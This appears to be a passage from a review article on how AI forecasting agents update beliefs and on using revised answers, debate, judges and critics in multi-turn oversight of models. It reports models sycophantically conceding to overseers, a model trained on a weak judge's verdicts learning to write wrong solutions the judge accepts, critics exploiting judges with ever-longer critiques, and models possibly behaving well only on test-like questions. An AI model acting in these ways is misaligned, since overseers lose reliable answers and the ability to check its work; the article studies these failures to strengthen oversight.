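When the model rated full texts without the agent's notes, it was best to ignore the ratings entirely or almost entirely. Adding the notes made the ratings useful, and replacing the full texts with summaries helped a little more. Free-text updating was still clearly better, even though Murphy chose α on the same questions, which favours the Bayesian methods. However, the ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, and Murphy's main agent used the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the free-text forecasts in this comparison also came from Pro,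 part of the gap may be due to the model. The result is evidence against this way of obtaining likelihoods, but Bayes' rule can still be used as a standard for judging updates.

Free-text updating also lets a model reconsider old evidence. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent went from 50% to 5% because such renamings usually fail, then to 65% after finding the US president's executive order. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches. When it submitted its answer, it cut the forecast to 28% because it had realized, from pages it had already seen, that the site used static map images, which take a long time to replace. The site didn't display the name before the deadline. The explicit method can't do this, because it adds weight only when new evidence arrives. But four other runs didn't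 notice the static maps, and the average forecast was 57%.

Writing down a belief at each step improved the scores of both Gemini models but not those of GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation across runs on the same market question fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Lower noise may therefore explain some of the gain, as it did for trained human forecasters.

### What AlphaBet does about unjustified changes

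*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents AlphaBet, a forecasting agent trained on events from Forecast-Dojo, which several of the same researchers worked on. In training, the open model GLM-4.5-Air forecast 1,028 past events at several dates each. At each date it earned a reward based on the Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls. No part of the reward penalises an unjustified change in the forecast. If the agent keeps a notebook, the training program checks only that the notebook has the right structure and agrees with the forecast.

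The Brier score only weakly discourages small unjustified changes to a forecast. In theory it is still enough, because it favours the right probability at every date, and a series of right probabilities never moves without reason. But if a forecast varies randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average penalty is only 0.0025 on the 0-to-1 scale. A correct forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so luck can easily hide the penalty.

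Chai and colleagues rewarded the research process instead. A judge model that wasn't shown the outcome scored each stretch of research, partly on whether changes in probability were proportionate to the new evidence. This addresses unjustified changes directly, but the forecasting model may learn to get higher scores from the judge without becoming more accurate.

AlphaBet's training lowered the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626 when the agent started afresh at each date, and to 0.630 when it carried a notebook from date to date. Training on only one date per event gave 0.668. The notebook did not improve the score, possibly because the agent received no reward at one date for notes that proved useful at a later one.

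Ye and colleagues tested whether AlphaBet searched better or judged better. They saved the articles each model had found, swapped them between the models, and had the models forecast without searching.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

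Better searching improved the scores by about 0.015. When both models had the same articles, AlphaBet beat the original model by about 0.06. Only about 0.024 of that advantage came from making better use of the evidence, and the rest was present without any articles.

### Scores for the updates themselves

Jenkins and Cardei (November 2026) score updates by how much a model's probability for the correct answer rises with each additional level of evidence. They call this the "update slope", but it differs from the measure of the same name used for revised probabilities. A model that starts at 90% on the correct answer can gain only 10 points, while one that starts at 50% can gain 50. Differences in raw increases therefore partly reflect how wrong each model was at the start.

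Jenkins and Cardei recommend accounting for the starting forecast. When they did, the association between early updates and final accuracy became about three times as strong. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the starting forecast and the early update together determine the forecast just before the last level. An update whose start and end points were not used in the other measures still predicted final accuracy, though less strongly.

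*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) instead measures how far the log odds move towards the true answer. Moving from 50% to 80% counts roughly the same as moving from 80% to 94%, since both multiply the odds by roughly four. The starting forecast therefore doesn't limit how large the measured change can be.

However, both measures can reward overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, raising the forecast from 70% to 100% increases the expected probability on the correct answer from 58% to 70%, but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. The log-odds measure has no upper limit, and Qwen3 without its reasoning mode responded most strongly by this measure but also had the worst Brier score. The gain in Brier score avoids this problem because it penalises updates that are too large.

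Ranking models takes many questions, whatever the measure. In Jenkins and Cardei's main set of 40 questions, differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. When the writer of the evidence didn't know the outcomes, the seven models updated too little to be ranked.

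## Using revised answers when overseeing a model over several turns

In multi-turn oversight, a person or another model questions an answer, criticises it or stages a debate about it before accepting it. The overseer hopes that an answer both sides eventually agree on is safer to use than the first one, but that depends on how they came to agree.

### Agreement produced by yielding

Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 two-option questions and its overseer is right on 60%, and their errors are independent.

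| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 480 | 320 |
| Model wrong | 120 | 80 |

They agree on 560 questions, and 480 of those shared answers (86%) are right. Agreement is useful evidence here because it raises the chance that the model is right from 80% to 86%.

Now suppose the overseer objects to the other 440 answers and the model always switches to the overseer's answer. It changes 320 right answers and 120 wrong ones. The model and the overseer now agree on every question, but the model's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%.

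The model's revised answers are copies of the overseer's, so they can't confirm that the overseer is right. Even if the model switches to the overseer's answer in only half of their disagreements, the model and overseer agree on 780 questions and are right on 540 of those, or 69%. An answer they agree on is then less likely to be right than the model's original answer was.

This process looks like a success to the overseer, who challenged 440 answers and each time saw the model concede and give the answer they expected. They can't tell the 120 real corrections from the 320 new errors, and they never looked at the 80 questions that they and the model both got wrong. If they had also challenged some answers they believed were right, the model would have abandoned those too, and it would have been obvious that the model was yielding.

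### Why debate between copies may not improve accuracy

Models can also change their answers to agree with each other. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, usually with a vote at the end. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the debate from that of the vote.

In their theory, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it saw giving that answer. Suppose an agent has a total weight of S and a probability p of answering correctly. It sees n answers, from agents whose average probability of being right is q. Its expected probability after the round is

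(p × S + q × n) / (S + n)

The main result assumes that q equals p, which is true when copies of one model start with the same weights and all see every answer. The expression then equals p, so expected belief in the right answer does not change, which is the martingale property. Debate moves the group towards the truth on some questions and away from it on others, with no average gain.

If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, a majority vote raises accuracy to 68%. But if a debate first brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote is still right only 60% of the time.

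The theory's weak point is that its agents count answers without considering the arguments for them, so it doesn't cover debates that could beat a vote because one agent gave a reason the others could check. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. Choi and colleagues used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

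| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Qwen's gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points without arithmetic. Qwen's arithmetic result also doesn't fit the theory well, because a single agent averaged 81%, and a neutral debate shouldn't leave the group less accurate than its average member.

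A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave nearly the same results with debate as with voting on the two datasets tested. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professional roles, two rounds of debate scored about 2 points higher than voting on medical questions but 13 points lower on grade-school maths.

They also tried making each agent keep any right answer it gave. This raised Qwen's average to about 83% after five rounds, but it requires access to the correct answers, as did the early self-correction studies that stopped revising once an answer was right. Another version had agents keep answers that matched the majority, which doesn't require the correct answers. It scored about 75%, still below a plain vote.

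In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate among ten copies of a small model with a control in which each copy revised its own answer alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was never more accurate. In the most extreme settings, copies adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time and agreement among them reached 90.1%. On up to 32.3% of questions, at least one copy had the right answer but was outvoted.

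*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) looked at debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. With two agents and no judge, 55% to 86% of these debates failed to end with both agents right. If the two had settled on one of their answers at random, about half would have failed. With three agents, the failure rate was 27% to 52%.

### Conditions under which debate helps

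Debate can improve accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extend the theory by having agents state their confidence and weight each other's answers by it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, and reads one answer that has a 60% chance of being right. If any answer adds 1, the agent's expected belief stays at 60%. If right answers add 2 because they come with more confidence, it rises to

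0.6 × 8/12 + 0.4 × 6/11 ≈ 61.8%

If wrong answers come with more confidence and add 2 instead, it falls to 58.2%. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to match stated confidence to accuracy and to take others' confidence into account.

With this training, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 33.5% for a vote. On a set of school science questions, debate scored 91.1% and the vote scored 88.0%. The vote appears to have been among untrained models, so part of the gain may come from better first answers. But the trained debaters also corrected more errors than untrained ones when both started from the same first answers.

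Diverse starting answers can help too. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers and kept the five that differed most, which raised the chance that at least one was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen. Most of that increase probably comes from drawing ten answers instead of five. A right answer is also useful only if the agents can recognise it. In ordinary debates, the diversity of the first answers barely correlated with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

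A third condition is that agents can judge the arguments they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this private critique to the theory. If the critique gives the right answer δ more weight than the agent's existing belief would, the expected belief rises in each round by

δ / (total weight so far + weight added this round)

The total weight keeps growing, so each round adds less. If the weight starts at 10 and grows by 6 per round, the fifth round gains 40% as much as the first. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. If the correlation between answers is ρ, N voters are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones, so five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7. To improve the critique, the researchers showed a model two of its own solutions, which often conflicted, and rewarded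 it for a right final answer. They report that this improved its debates and the answers it gave when working alone.

Another option is to debate only some questions. In the system described by Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a lead model consults others only when its own answer looks uncertain. They prove that the gain in accuracy is at least

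share of uncertain questions × chance that a consulted model is right × improvement from reading a right answer

If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, the gain is 3 points. But the proof assumes that consulting other models does no harm when they are all wrong, which is false if the lead model gives in easily to the others. The lead model also never consults them when it is confident in a wrong answer.

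### Debates before a judge

An overseer who can't solve a problem may still be able to judge an argument about it. In a judged debate, two models defend different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a person or a weaker model gives the verdict. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, arguing that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. To measure whether a debate helps, an evaluator records the judge's verdict before the debate and after each round, and compares these verdicts with those of judges who saw no debate. A common alternative is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

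In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion with other judges |
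|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| People in groups, debate | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | – |

The gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the people started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. By design, about half of them held a false belief about the topic, which partly explains the low start. The percentages imply a group of 92, which is small enough for chance to explain the gap between 57.6% and 50%. The 63.0% in the second row is clearly better than guessing. Among the models, only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance would explain, and Gemma ended up no better than guessing.

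Discussion among the human judges added nothing. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was optional, judges in the minority gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong ones 17.7% of the time. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The prompts told the judges what to believe about each topic, so judges who disagree naturally may behave differently.

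A judge may need only one round of criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, its verdict after the first critique matched its verdict after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

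In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking themselves when they had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test a critic and a judge for both problems before relying on them.

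Experts who are free to change sides can help a weak judge more than debaters with fixed sides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected 620 difficult questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. Weak judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% after a debate with fixed sides, 57.0% after reading each expert's separate arguments, and 62.1% when the experts tried to resolve their disagreement together.

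Simple baselines do about as well, though. Choosing between the experts' answers at random would score 50%, and always accepting the more accurate expert's first answer would score 64.6%. An overseer could identify that expert using a small set of questions with known answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also contributed very little, since the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases and it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607.

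The published counts show how well each expert decided when to switch. The table gives the harm and recovery rates per turn.

| Expert | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its agreement with the other expert was almost no evidence that the expert was right. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more selective about when it switched.

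### Critique within teams of agents

An overseer may also receive work from a team of agents that have already reviewed one another's work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this review makes the work safer. They asked a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

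The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. Review by separate agents, the other programmers or the manager did not reliably close the gap. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

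Much of the problem was that agents stuck to their own part of the program. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This association doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the whole gap, and it was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

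The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. All the models were Claude models, so others may respond differently. Still, an overseer has good reason to name one person or agent who must check the complete result, and not to count several partial approvals as a full check.

### An oversight procedure

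The following procedure lets an overseer measure whether revisions help before relying on them.

1. Save the initial answer before anyone objects to it, and keep it alongside the revised one. The overseer should also write down their own view first and keep it from the model, so that any agreement is independent. This fails if the model holds back on its first attempt, which some rewards for improvement encourage.

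2. Log the message, document or tool output that came just before the change. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it may have made up the reason afterwards. If a message combines pressure with evidence, the log can't show which one mattered, so the overseer should test the two separately.

3. Challenge a random sample of answers, including ones that seem right. Doing this in a copy of the conversation protects the answer in use. The results will mislead if the test challenges are milder or harsher than real objections.

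4. Mix in questions with known answers, and use them to calculate the harm and recovery rates. These rates won't carry over to real work if the test questions are easier or if the model can recognise them.

5. Require the model to name the new evidence or the error behind each change, and have someone check it. "89 × 97 = 8,633" takes one multiplication to confirm. This step fails if the model invents a plausible error and the checker just repeats the explanation, as some of the judges did with their critics.

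6. Accept only the kinds of change that repaired more answers than they broke. The rule needs new measurements whenever the model, the instructions or the type of question changes.

For example, suppose a model gets 160 of 200 two-option test questions right, and then faces a challenge on all of them.

| Reason for the change | Repairs | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| A named error that a check confirmed | 8 | 1 |
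| No reason that anyone could check | 6 | 19 |

Keeping every initial answer gives 80% accuracy, and accepting every revision gives 77%. Accepting only the confirmed changes gives 167 right answers, or 83.5%. That rule would still be worth using even if breaking one right answer counted as much as repairing five wrong ones.

The unexplained changes are of little help in deciding which answers to doubt. The initial answer was wrong in 6 of those 25 cases (24%), compared with 20% overall. The result for confirmed changes is favourable but based on only nine questions, and a 95% interval for the share that are breakages runs from near zero to almost half. The overseer should therefore test the rule on a new, larger set of questions before using it.

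These measures become less reliable if a developer trains the model on them. Rewarding only a low harm rate can make the model too reluctant to change its answers, as some of the training against sycophancy did, and rewarding only recovery can make it change them too readily. Rewarding both means the model can't score well simply by always keeping or always changing its answers, but it may still learn to behave well only on questions that look like tests. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the overseer teaches it to give in when the overseer disagrees.

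Rewarding a model for a judge's approval teaches it to persuade that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

Adding a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

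The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful detail. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, letting the first model reply to the critique made up for the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they didn't train their models on the verdicts.

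Overseers can detect this kind of failure by keeping some questions with known answers out of training. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy on those questions doesn't, the model is learning to persuade the judge.
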